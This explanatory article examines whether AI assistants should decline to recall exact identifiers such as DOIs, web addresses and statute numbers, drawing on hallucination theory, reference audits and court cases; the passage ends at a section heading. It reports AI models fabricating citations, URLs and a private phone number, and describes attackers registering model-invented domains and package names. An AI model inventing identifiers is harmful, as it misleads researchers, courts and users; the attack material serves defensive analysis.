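# When an AI assistant should refuse to produce exact identifiers from memory

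## What exact identifiers are and why recall of them fails

An exact identifier is a string that points to one thing and is useless or misleading if any part of it is wrong. Examples include DOIs, web addresses, email addresses, statute numbers and dates. An AI assistant recalls an identifier from memory when its language model produces the string from its weights, the numerical values it acquires in training, without looking it up or copying it from the conversation. An identifier recalled this way can be correctly formatted and still be wrong.

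Suppose a user gives an assistant the title of an article that *Nature* published in April 2026 and asks for its DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code for a document or other object. The correct DOI is 10.1038/s41586-026-10549-w. The assistant can respond in four ways. It can decline to give the DOI, which researchers call abstention, whether or not it also helps the user find it. It can look the DOI up in a resolver, a service or register that shows what an identifier points to. It can answer from memory when its confidence is above some threshold and decline otherwise. Or it can answer from memory and warn that it has not verified the DOI.

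An identifier in an answer may also come from the user, for example in a pasted reference list, and then the assistant only has to copy it. An identifier's provenance is its source (the user, a tool result or the model's memory). The four policies differ in how they treat strings that come from memory, so it matters what kind of string an exact identifier is and how a model gets one wrong.

### Four properties of an exact identifier

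The value of an exact identifier is largely arbitrary and must match exactly. A reader cannot tell whether it is correct by looking at it, but can check it against a register. A summary of the same *Nature* article, by contrast, draws its content from the article and can be worded in different ways. An informed reader may notice errors in the summary, but no register holds a correct version.

DOIs are deliberately arbitrary. Each has a prefix, consisting of 10, a full stop and a code for the registering organisation, followed by a slash and a suffix that the organisation chooses. According to the International DOI Foundation's *Numbering*, a chapter of the DOI Handbook, "nothing at all can or should be inferred from the number". The current standard, ISO's *Information and documentation — Digital object identifier system*, also defines a DOI as an opaque string. Nobody can correct or delete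 a DOI, so a journal name or date in it would remain even if the journal changed its name or the date turned out to be wrong. Crossref's *Constructing your DOIs*, the guidance of an agency that registers DOIs for scholarly publishers, therefore recommends random suffixes. It also advises against plain sequences, because software may try to predict DOIs that nobody has registered. The generator in DataCite's *DOI Basics* produces suffixes such as 9te8-5h68 from the ten digits and 23 of the letters. Eight of these characters allow up to about 1.4 trillion combinations under a single prefix.

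In practice, some DOIs follow a readable pattern. The publisher MDPI builds its DOIs from the prefix 10.3390, the journal's name or an abbreviation of it, and the volume, issue and article numbers, according to its *Importance of Digital Object Identifiers for Open Science*. Crossref gives 10.3390/s18020479 as an example of good, opaque practice, but anyone who knows MDPI's scheme can read it as the journal *Sensors*, volume 18, issue 2, article 479. The preprint server arXiv uses an even more regular scheme, in which each paper's DOI is the prefix 10.48550 followed by its arXiv identifier, so an assistant that has the identifier can work out the DOI. The identifier itself consists of the year and month followed by a running count within that month, and nothing about the paper's content determines the count.

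Such rules also go out of date. According to openRxiv's *Understanding DOIs for preprints* (2025), new preprints on bioRxiv and medRxiv, two servers for biology and medicine, have carried the DOI prefix 10.64898 since 1 December 2025. A model trained only on text from before that date would tend to give a new preprint the old prefix.

Email addresses are guessable to about the same degree. Many employers use a naming pattern, so someone who has one employee's address can often guess a colleague's. But *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) lists two addresses from a single university department, and one puts the initial before the surname while the other puts it after. The two also differ after the @ sign. The web address of an organisation's home page often follows from its name, but the address of a document deep in the site seldom does. Statute numbers mostly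 reflect the order in which a legislature or an editor arranged the laws. Some dates, such as that of a United States presidential election, follow from a rule, but birthdays don't.

One wrong character can make an exact identifier fail. DOIs ignore the difference between capital and small letters, but almost any other change breaks them. Crossref accepts only the ordinary hyphen, so the link breaks if a word processor turns it into a dash. In a web address, capitals don't matter in the domain name, but they may matter in the rest, depending on the server. A statute number that is off by one is worse than a broken link, because it usually leads to another real section. For example, citing section 106 of the United States copyright statute instead of section 107 sends the reader to the list of the copyright owner's rights instead of fair use.

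None of these errors is visible in the identifier itself. Invented references look so much like real ones that even experts in the subject have trouble spotting them, according to *Comparison of reference management software with new artificial intelligence-based tools*. A program can't tell from a string's format whether it is a real DOI, either. In *Falsehoods Programmers believe about DOIs*, Wass (2024) draws on ten years at Crossref and reports that some publishers have printed DOI-like strings they never registered. He advises resolving the string to be sure.

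The registers vary a good deal in quality. DOIs have the best one, a public resolver backed by records that list each work's title and authors. A web address can be tested by opening it, but pages move, and Wass notes that publishers can change the address of an article's page while its DOI stays the same. Email has no general public directory. Governments publish their statutes, but checking a citation requires reading the section as well as finding it. Reference works list the birthdays of well-known people, but no public source exists for most other people.

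| Identifier | What a rule can supply | What a small slip produces | What can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI | The prefix; sometimes the whole string | An error page or an unrelated work | Resolver and its records |
| Web address | Often the home page | An error page or a different page | Opening the page |
| Email address | Often a likely pattern | A bounced message or a message to a stranger | No general public register |
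| Statute number | Little beyond the format | Usually another real provision | The official text |
| Date | Little, except for scheduled events | Another real date | Reference works, for well-known people and events |

A wrong identifier is easier to notice when few of the possible strings are in use. When a publisher assigns random DOI suffixes, a wrong DOI is unlikely to match another article and should lead to an error page. When articles are numbered in sequence, a slightly wrong DOI often leads to a different article. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental health. Of the 33 DOIs that the model attached to non-existent works, 12 failed to open and 21 led to real but unrelated articles. *Computerized diagnostic decision support systems* reports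 a similar pattern in ChatGPT-4's references, with 83 incorrect DOIs and 42 non-existent ones.

A fabrication is an identifier or reference that corresponds to nothing real, and a substitution is a real identifier that belongs to something else. A reader who opens a wrong DOI will usually notice either one, because it leads to an error page or an article on another subject. An automatic check that tests only whether the DOI exists will catch the fabrication but miss the substitution. A birthday has no link to open, and a wrong date is still a real date, so the error can go unnoticed in a document for years.

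### How a model writes a string that it has not learned

A language model writes in tokens, chunks of text that may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the tokens so far, and one of them goes into the reply. The probability of a whole string is the product of the steps:

$$p(w_1 w_2 \dots w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

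A model can predict the first part of the *Nature* DOI discussed earlier from patterns. Every DOI begins with "10.", so the opening is almost certain. The DOIs of other *Nature* articles make 1038 and then s41586 likely, and 026 matches the year 2026. But unless the model memorized this DOI in training, the digits 10549 and the final letter are no more likely than many other endings. Each ending then has a low probability, but the model still produces one. If every digit were equally likely, the chance of getting those five right would be one in 100,000, and a reader couldn't tell from the finished string which parts were guessed.

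OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains the contrast with an analogy. ("Hallucination" is the field's word for a plausible, confidently worded falsehood in a model's output.) An algorithm can learn to label photographs of pets as cats or dogs, but it would always make errors if it had to label them with the pets' birthdays, however advanced it was, because a photograph contains no information about the date. Spelling and matching brackets follow consistent patterns, so errors in them disappear as models grow. A rare, arbitrary fact is like a pet's birthday because it can't be predicted from such patterns.

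The same split can appear within a single reference. When GPT-4o cited works that did exist, Linardon and colleagues found that the DOI was wrong in 38% of cases and the title in 16%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a starker example from a small trial. DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday as day and month, and told to answer only if it knew. It gave 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three answers followed the format, but each was different and all were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

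Generating text token by token explains why a wrong answer looks polished, but why the model gives a wrong answer at all is a statistical question. Kalai and colleagues point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time, and their analysis covers any model that fits the distribution of its training text, whatever order it writes in.

### The singleton rate

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) answer that question for models that have just finished pretraining, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* article in the example above. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token over a huge body of text. They show that such a model's rate of hallucination on arbitrary facts is at least about the fraction of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20%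 of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

The argument starts from an easier task, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid. A classifier receives a statement and has to say whether it is valid or an error, where half of the test statements are valid and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as such a classifier: one counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. Writing valid statements turns out to be harder than recognising them, by a factor of about two:

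$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is erroneous, err_iiv is the model's error rate as a classifier, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration. If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, no classifier can do better than chance, so err_iiv is one half and twice that is one. The ratio |V|/|E| is small, since each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones. A model that answers such questions anyway will therefore be wrong nearly every time.

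What remains is to estimate how often such questions come up. The theorem for arbitrary facts assumes that each question c has a single right answer, drawn at random from a set of possible answers and independent of the answers to all other questions. The training text consists of N examples, some of which may be abstentions ("I don't know"). A question is a singleton if it appears with an answer exactly once, and the singleton rate sr is the number of singletons divided by N. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

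$$\mathrm{err} \ge \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c. For birthdays |E_c| is 364, so the second term costs about half a percentage point. With a billion training examples the third term costs another half point. A singleton rate of 20% then gives a floor of about 18.9%, less δ. With only a million examples the third term grows to almost 12 points and the floor drops below 8%, so the theorem has force only for large bodies of text. For DOIs with random suffixes the second term all but vanishes, because the wrong answers run into the billions or more.

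The errors in the theorem fall on facts that the text does not contain, and facts that appear once matter because they are used to estimate how many of those there are. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If one in five examples in a large sample is the only one of its kind, then about one in five further draws will be of a kind that the sample lacks. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* treats the missing birthdays as if they were drawn at random after training, since training cannot reflect an answer that is missing from the text. Any date the model favours therefore has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

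The supplement also describes a model whose error rate is close to the floor. It memorises every answer in the training text without error, abstains as often as the text does, and picks a date at random for everyone else. Its error rate is at most about the singleton rate. Even perfect memory of the text therefore doesn't prevent errors if the model keeps answering questions about what the text doesn't contain.

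That condition limits the theorem. The term δ compares the share of the model's own output with the share of true text that consists of statements to which the model gives a probability above the cut-off. When the shares agree, the model is calibrated in the narrow sense that it reproduces the statistics of its source. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, since a model with a large gap could fit the text better by scaling those probabilities up or down. But a model can avoid the theorem's minimum error rate if it gives up this calibration, most simply by abstaining. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, as Kalai and colleagues noted in the 2025 preprint, and for the same reason OpenAI rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A few abstentions in the training text are not enough, because a calibrated model abstains only as often as abstentions appear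 in that text, and writers seldom mention that someone's birthday is unknown.

So the theorem describes the model an assistant is built from, before further training. Kalai and colleagues write that a model which has learned not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in their sense. This need not be a defect. In the more common sense, a model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, and such a model can still decline to answer far more often than its training text would.

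The theorem also assumes that users ask about things in the same proportions as the text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect higher error rates where it fails. It probably fails for identifiers, since people have less need to ask for a string they see everywhere.

Miao and Kearns made the first empirical test of the relationship. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film facts and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. This slope is half what the headline result might lead a reader to expect, but miscalibration also rose, and the inequality allows for that. They also fine-tuned small neural language models on invented biographies with birth dates, and hallucination again increased when more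 facts appeared only once. The size of the effect varied so much between models and data sets that they declined to give coefficients. These results support the direction of the theorem but don't establish how much hallucination to expect from a large commercial model.

### Why published works are a harder case

References to published work do not fit this account well, as Kalai and colleagues themselves point out. Authors and publishers want a publication to be known, so it appears on the author's web page, in a curriculum vitae, on a publication server, in announcements of talks and in the reference lists of other articles. Few publications should therefore be singletons, yet references have been a prominent source of hallucinations. The theorem still holds, because it sets only a minimum rate of hallucination and a model may do worse for other reasons, but rarity cannot be the whole explanation.

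Kalai and colleagues suggest that models may get references wrong because they represent them poorly, though they do not test this. A database of publication titles from the training text would return them reliably, but a neural network is a less reliable store. Their clearest example of poor representation is letter counting. Models handle text as tokens rather than letters, which makes it hard to count the Ds in a word even though the rule is trivial.

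For DOIs, the two causes are hard to separate. Many reference lists omit the DOI, so it may be much rarer in training text than the article's title. If rarity is the main cause, a model should get a famous article's DOI right. If the main cause is how the network stores such strings, fame will help less, and the model may give a well-known article a neighbour's DOI. The reviews that Linardon and colleagues collected suggest that rarity plays at least some part. GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depressive disorder, which is heavily studied, and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, which has a much smaller literature.

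## The case for declining by default

Declining by default keeps the model from guessing identifiers, which matters because readers can't tell from an identifier whether it was guessed. The assistant gives an exact identifier only if the user or a tool has supplied it, however confident the model is in its memory. A developer can allow exceptions, but has to define them in advance instead of letting the model decide in each conversation.

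People who hold this position tend to apply it to one kind of identifier. *Hallucination in LLM-generated citations* (2026), from scriptorium, a project that builds AI tools for critiquing and editing scientific manuscripts, applies it to references and rules that no tool should generate a citation from the model's memory. A tool that critiques a manuscript may flag a suspicious citation, and a tool that rewrites text may move the author's existing citations. Only a tool that searches a bibliographic database could add a new one, and the author would have to confirm it. The developers rely partly on error rates from 2023, when GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its citations and GPT-4 18%. They acknowledge that newer models probably do better, but they don't expect fabrication to disappear, because they think it results from how language models work. OpenAI argues that hallucination is avoidable because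 a model can abstain, which is what the rule requires.

Anthropic applies a similar rule to web addresses. According to the instructions reproduced in thepete's *Claude Code System Prompt*, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, must not generate or guess a URL unless it is confident that the URL will help the user with programming. It may use URLs from the user's messages and files. The programming exception depends on the URL's purpose, not on whether the URL is correct.

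### Why a wrong identifier can cost more than a missing one

People who follow a DOI or dial a phone number normally rely on it without checking, because checking would mean doing the search that the identifier was supposed to save them.

A false identifier also gives the reader little reason to check it. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) examine a reference that an AI model invented, to an article on single-session interventions for mental health. The first author is a real researcher who has published on such interventions, and the co-authors have published with that researcher. The journal exists, the volume number fits the year, and the page numbers are plausible for the volume. The DOI does not resolve, but it begins like the DOIs of other papers in the journal.

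The person who finds the error often never saw the conversation. Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, that a paper in a dental journal had cited a work under his name that he didn't recognise. The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference gave the journal as *Nature* and the DOI didn't lead to the preprint. Cabanac reported the error in January 2026 and the journal corrected it in March. One of the dental paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that a language model had suggested the citation and that it had slipped in during drafting.

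Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, describes the same imbalance in legal research. A wrong citation can reach a court filing, while a needless abstention costs a lawyer one extra lookup. Demir scores a system by counting its needless abstentions and adding *k* points for each wrong citation, where *k* is how many times worse a wrong citation is. This scoring also shows when a flat rule pays. Suppose an assistant would answer correctly with probability *p*. Always answering then costs *k*(1 − *p*) per request and always declining costs *p*, so declining is cheaper when

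$$k > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the assistant is right half the time, declining is better whenever a wrong answer is worse than a needless refusal. If it is right 90% of the time, a wrong answer has to be more than nine times as bad as a needless refusal, and at 99% it has to be more than 99 times as bad. The case for always declining therefore weakens as recall improves, unless errors are very harmful. Demir knows of no empirical estimate of this ratio, *k*, for legal research and uses 1, 5 and 10 as illustrations. The comparison also assumes that the assistant must either answer everything or decline everything, but a model that can tell which of its answers are right can do better than either policy.

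A flat rule has two advantages that don't depend on *k*. Users can predict what the assistant will do, so they learn that any DOI in its answers came from a source. An auditor can also check compliance from the conversation alone, by searching the user's messages and the tool results for every string in the answer that looks like a DOI or a web address. A string that appears in neither breaks the rule, whether or not it is correct. Auditing a confidence threshold would also require the right answers and a measure of the model's confidence. scriptorium has a related requirement for its editing tools, that every citation in the original text must reappear in the same form in the edited text. Such checks work better for DOIs than for dates or statute numbers, which people write in many ways.

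### Invented references in published research

Scholarly references provide the best evidence of harm, because large databases list the works that exist. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and the biomedical journal archive PubMed Central. They searched two bibliographic databases for the title of each reference and matched 95.1%. They then used a language model to remove entries that weren't academic works, repaired badly extracted titles and searched again, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they looked for the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

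A real title can fail to match because the databases don't cover every work and software misreads some reference lists. Zhao and colleagues therefore didn't label individual references as invented. The share of unmatched references had been fairly stable until late 2022, so they took that share as the normal error rate and counted only the excess above it. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. From this they estimate at least 146,932 non-existent references in the four collections in 2025, assuming that the trend continued after the data end in August. They still consider the figure conservative, because they allow for spelling and formatting errors and count only titles that don't exist.

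Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University reported an audit of PubMed Central in a 2026 letter in *The Lancet*. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes their method. They began with 126 million references in papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Their software fetched the record each reference's identifier pointed to and compared it with the details in the citing paper. When the two didn't match, it searched for the work in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. They counted a reference as fabricated if it appeared in none of the four.

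An analysis published as a letter found 4,046 fabricated references among the 97.1 million it could verify, spread over 2,810 papers. In 2023 about one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The share rose to one in 458 for 2025, and among papers from the opening seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277. The detection system had a precision of 91%, so about one in eleven of the references it flagged may be genuine. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, notes that the letter gives few details of its methods.

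In both audits the steepest rise began around mid-2024, but the estimated levels differ widely. The *Lancet* figures for late 2025 imply a rate of roughly 0.013% of references, about a twentieth of what Zhao and colleagues estimate for the same archive a few months earlier. A likely reason is that Topaz and colleagues could verify only references with a PubMed identifier, as Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, points out. Invented works seldom have one. The higher estimate could also include some ordinary matching errors that became more common after 2022. Naddaf and Quill suggest a larger problem than the *Lancet* letter does. With the company Grounded AI, they screened about 4,000 publications from 2025, checked the 100 most suspicious by hand and found that 65 had at least one invalid reference. At a rate of 65 in about 4,000, more than 110,000 of the year's roughly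 seven million publications would have one.

None of these figures measures how often DOIs are wrong. Zhao and colleagues looked only at titles, and Topaz and colleagues classed a real work with the wrong identifier as an ordinary reference error. Both totals therefore omit wrong DOIs on real references, which were common in the reviews that Linardon and colleagues collected.

The evidence that AI caused the rise in non-existent references is strong but indirect. Zhao and colleagues estimated the use of language models from the wording of arXiv abstracts. Fields with more signs of AI writing had more non-existent references (a correlation of 0.44), and so did individual papers with more of these signs. Grounded AI also reports that the citation errors of 2025 differ in kind from those it saw before language models became common. Topaz and colleagues mention other possible contributors, including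 changes in which journals PubMed Central indexes and the growth of paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts), though paper mills may well use AI themselves.

It is less clear how many of these references came from a model's memory. Topaz and colleagues partly attribute the delay between ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and the surge in mid-2024 to the months that journals take to publish. But preprints appear much faster and show the same delay, so it must have another cause too. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the surge may reflect newer assistants that search the web and generate citations from what they find. If so, a rule against citing from memory would have prevented only some of the errors.

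Once an invented reference is in a manuscript, few people catch it. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. When they traced bioRxiv preprints to their journal versions, they found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the papers that Topaz and colleagues identified. Some invented works now have their own entries in Google Scholar because other papers cite them, so even a reader who looks one up there may conclude that it exists.

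The errors vary in seriousness. Of the affected papers in the *Lancet* audit, 91% had only one or two fabricated references, and Topaz told Retraction Watch that many were probably honest mistakes. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the audit "simplistic" because it didn't separate references that support a paper's conclusions from incidental ones. In one paper on urinary surgery, however, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were fabricated.

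### arXiv's sanctions

An invented reference can now do a researcher far more harm than having to look one up. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a language model's output. According to 404 Media, his examples included hallucinated references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an offer to change a summary further. He reasoned that such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper". After the ban, authors can post work on arXiv only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already accepted it.

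The Next Web reports that a section chair has to confirm each ban and that authors can appeal. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later described a somewhat softer practice to CERN Courier (2026). Authors can request reinstatement after the year, and arXiv requires prior peer review only in some cases, typically for three submissions. It usually holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed. It would let a collaboration of thousands identify and discipline the person who posted the paper.

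arXiv presents the ban as enforcement of existing standards, so it didn't create a new duty. Critics doubt that it can enforce them, and Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* carries that objection in its headline. arXiv uses a detection algorithm and complaints from readers, but Sigurðsson says that detection tools have a short useful life because AI tools and users' behaviour keep changing. The ban also seems to leave most wrong identifiers alone. Tay distinguishes references to works that don't exist, arXiv's main target, from real references with a small error. A wrong digit in the DOI of a real paper could be a typing mistake, and it would hardly count as incontrovertible evidence of anything.

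### Invented authorities in court

Courts face a similar problem in legal filings. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, usually fake citations. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

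The number of new cases is falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". The counts for the latest quarters may still rise as he learns of more decisions, and the database can't include fakes that no court noticed. Even so, the trend counts against the claim that the problem is as bad with newer models as it was before.

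A case citation is an exact identifier. In the United States, it gives the volume and page of a printed series, and a wrong number may lead to a different case. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) divides false case citations into five groups, including those that match no case, those that combine one case's name with another's number, and those that give the wrong page within the right case.

Charlotin lists invented case law separately from invented "legal norms", such as statutes and regulations. Of the 50 latest decisions in the database in mid-November 2025, 39 involved invented cases and only four involved an invented norm. In one of the four, a tribunal in British Columbia found that a lawyer had relied on a "Fraudulent Transactions Act" that the province doesn't have. The low count of invented norms doesn't show that models recall statute numbers well, because lawyers may cite more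 cases than statutes. Also, a wrong section number usually leads to a real provision, so a court may see a misreading of the law instead of an invention.

*LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do legal work, distinguishes between types of citation error. Citing article 1300 of China's Civil Code is a fabrication, because the code has only 1,260 articles. Citing article 1062 as the rule on a couple's joint debts is a misapplication, because that article covers their joint property. A third type of error cites the right article but the wrong paragraph. Checking that the provision exists catches only the first type.

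The harm again reaches people who had no part in the conversation. In *Cojom v. Roblen*, a federal case in Connecticut, a lawyer cited three invented cases against an opponent who had no lawyer and couldn't be expected to spot them. The judge had to investigate, and wrote that the time would have been better spent on the merits of this and other cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports the same complaint from other judges. In a Colorado case, the court fined a lawyer $3,000 and added $25,000 in costs. Invented citations also end up in published decisions, because judges quote them when explaining what went wrong. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how legal databases represent them. One decision in Charlotin's list carries an editor's note that some of its citations don't exist and that their links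 have been removed.

Some matters in the data may not involve faulty recall by AI. In a Missouri case that Charlotin lists, the court later accepted a technical audit suggesting that a person, not AI, had made the errors. And when Demir examined the database in October 2026, 933 of its 2,203 matters involved a real authority cited for a point it doesn't support, an error that a rule against recalled identifiers wouldn't have prevented.

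### Web addresses that an attacker can register

An invented web address can be more dangerous than an invented DOI. Only organisations with a DOI prefix can register a DOI, so an invented one usually wastes time at worst, but anyone can register an unused domain name for a few dollars. If a model tells a bank's customers to log in at an address whose domain nobody owns, an attacker can register the domain, copy the bank's login page and collect passwords. The attacker can find such addresses by asking the model questions that customers might ask, without access to its inner workings.

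For *Large Language Models Are Falling for Phishing Scams* (2025), Netcraft, which sells protection against online fraud, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models where to log in to the sites of 50 brands. The models gave addresses on 97 domains. The brands controlled 64 of these, another 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive, and five belonged to unrelated businesses. Attackers could exploit such errors, but Netcraft didn't count any victims.

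Programmers install software packages by their exact names, so anyone can publish a harmful package under a name that a model invented and wait for programmers to install it. The attack works only if the model gives later users the same wrong name. An attacker could do little with errors that change each time, like DeepSeek-V3's answers about Adam Kalai's birthday. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and found that about 20% of the recommended packages didn't exist. When they reran a set of prompts ten times, 43% of the invented names came back every time.

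This argument applies most strongly to the domain name. If a model invents a page on a domain its real owner controls, the link normally leads to an error page, and an outsider can't put anything there. The argument also suggests that Claude Code's instructions make an exception for programming because it makes the tool more useful, not because programmers are thought to be safe, since attackers target them too.

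### When a correct answer also does harm

An assistant has a further reason to decline requests for email addresses, phone numbers and birth dates, because a correct answer can do more harm than a wrong one. A correct DOI harms nobody, but someone can use a private phone number to harass its owner, and a birth date can help a fraudster impersonate someone.

The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour, instructs the assistant to refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available somewhere online. What counts as private depends on the context. For instance, the assistant may give a public official's office phone number but not their personal one.

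An assistant should decline to give a DOI from memory because it may be wrong, so that reason no longer applies once the assistant has looked the DOI up or the user has supplied it. It should decline to give a private person's phone number to protect that person's privacy, even if a lookup confirms the number. A developer who writes one rule for both cases will probably get one of them wrong, either by withholding a hospital's switchboard number that a tool has just found or by giving out a home address because the model's confidence is high.

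Wrong personal details can also harm people. A message to a guessed email address may deliver confidential information to a stranger. In June 2025 the *Guardian* reported, in *'It's terrifying': WhatsApp AI helper mistakenly shares user's number*, that a man had asked Meta's assistant for a train company's helpline and received the private number of someone in another part of England. Because this substitution error produced a working number, a stranger answered. Meta said the number was on a public website and had the same first five digits as the real helpline.

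In the European Union, false personal data may also break the law, because the General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and gives people the right to have errors corrected. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure. ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date of birth for this person instead of indicating that it lacked the information. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by blocking all information about the person. The Austrian authority passed the complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which told TechCrunch in March 2025 that it was still handling the case. That month noyb filed a second complaint, in Norway, for a man whom ChatGPT had described as the murderer of his children.

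If ChatGPT had declined to give the date of birth, the first complaint would have had no basis, whether or not the model could correct what it had learned. But privacy is a weak reason to withhold the birthdays of many public figures, because reference works print them. The remaining reason is the risk of error.

### What a blanket rule withholds

The main objection to a flat rule is that it treats identifiers the model knows the same as those it would have to invent. An assistant that has a paper's arXiv identifier can work out its DOI from a fixed pattern, and forbidding this protects nobody. A strict ban on recalled dates would be absurd, since the assistant couldn't say when the Second World War ended. Any usable rule therefore needs a boundary, but basing it on how well known a fact is requires the judgement that the rule was meant to avoid. A developer can reduce this problem by setting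 the boundary by type, for example banning recalled DOIs and email addresses but not the dates of historical events.

Demir's experiment gives some idea of how many right answers a cautious model withholds. The models read a passage from a court opinion that cites an earlier case, then chose which of several statements described what that case had decided, or "none". In 1,670 of 5,314 items, Demir had replaced the correct statement with a similar one, so the right choice was "none". Six ordinary language models still picked a statement in 38% to 86% of those items. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so in 30%. But it also chose "none" in 26.2% of the items that did contain the right answer, compared with under 8% for each of the ordinary models. A model that declined every item would have withheld all the right answers. The models were choosing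 from a list, so these rates don't carry over to recall from memory.

A refusal may also send users to a worse source. Someone who gets no DOI from one chatbot can ask another that will guess, or copy an invented reference from a paper. People without a lawyer are especially at risk. Hicks observes that they often turn to AI because they can't get a lawyer, and they are less likely to subscribe to a legal database. But the next source may also be better, because there are free registers for the identifiers that matter most to them, such as the citation lookup of the Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records. How often refused users end up with a worse answer would have to be measured, since the number of invented references in the literature doesn't show it.

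Defenders of the rule reply that an assistant that declines to give an identifier can still help by giving the title, authors and approximate year, and naming the register to search. Small errors in these details are tolerable, since a search engine will usually find an article from a title with a word missing. If a lookup tool is available, the assistant can run the search itself instead of refusing.

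This reply works well when the user already has a particular source in mind. It is weaker when the user asks the assistant to suggest sources, because the model may invent the title and authors too. To avoid this, the simulated peer reviewer in scriptorium names the kind of support that is missing, such as a recent meta-analysis, instead of a particular article. Such advice is less convenient than a reference, but an author can't paste it into a bibliography by mistake.

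## The case for looking identifiers up

People who favour lookup think an assistant with tools should search the register itself instead of sending the user there. Under their rule, every exact identifier in an answer comes from the user or a tool result, and the model uses memory only to form the query, where small errors do little harm.

Developers can enforce this provenance rule in software. Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), in *MuninAI*, describe Munin, an assistant that research groups can run on their own computers. Its tool for reading papers accepts a title in place of a DOI because, they argue, a model that didn't know the right DOI would otherwise make up a plausible one. When the model does pass a DOI to the tool, Munin can flag it if it appears in neither the user's input nor an earlier tool output. After each answer, another check flags any URL that doesn't appear in any tool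 result.

According to Fischer and colleagues, the worst case is an invented DOI that happens to lead to a real paper. The assistant reads the wrong paper and quotes it accurately, and none of Munin's other checks catches the error. The search therefore has to start from the title, not from a recalled DOI.

The same idea works for documents that a developer supplies. OpenAI's developer guide *citation formatting* recommends giving each document a short, stable label, such as "file1", for the model to cite. Software can then replace the label with the document's web address, so the model never has to write the address.

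Users have also set this rule themselves. Paul (2026), in *Understanding Fable's Hallucination Mitigation Techniques*, had a standing instruction telling AI models to "never derive a URL from your own memory". In June 2026, Paul asked Anthropic's Claude Fable whether the instruction was still necessary. Fable replied that the practice was still necessary. It wrote that a URL should come from a live search or a successful fetch, and that the author, title, venue and year on the page should match the citation. A model's account of its own habits is weak evidence of what it does, but the advice about matching is sound, because checking only that a link works would miss one that leads to the wrong source.

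### One DOI request, step by step

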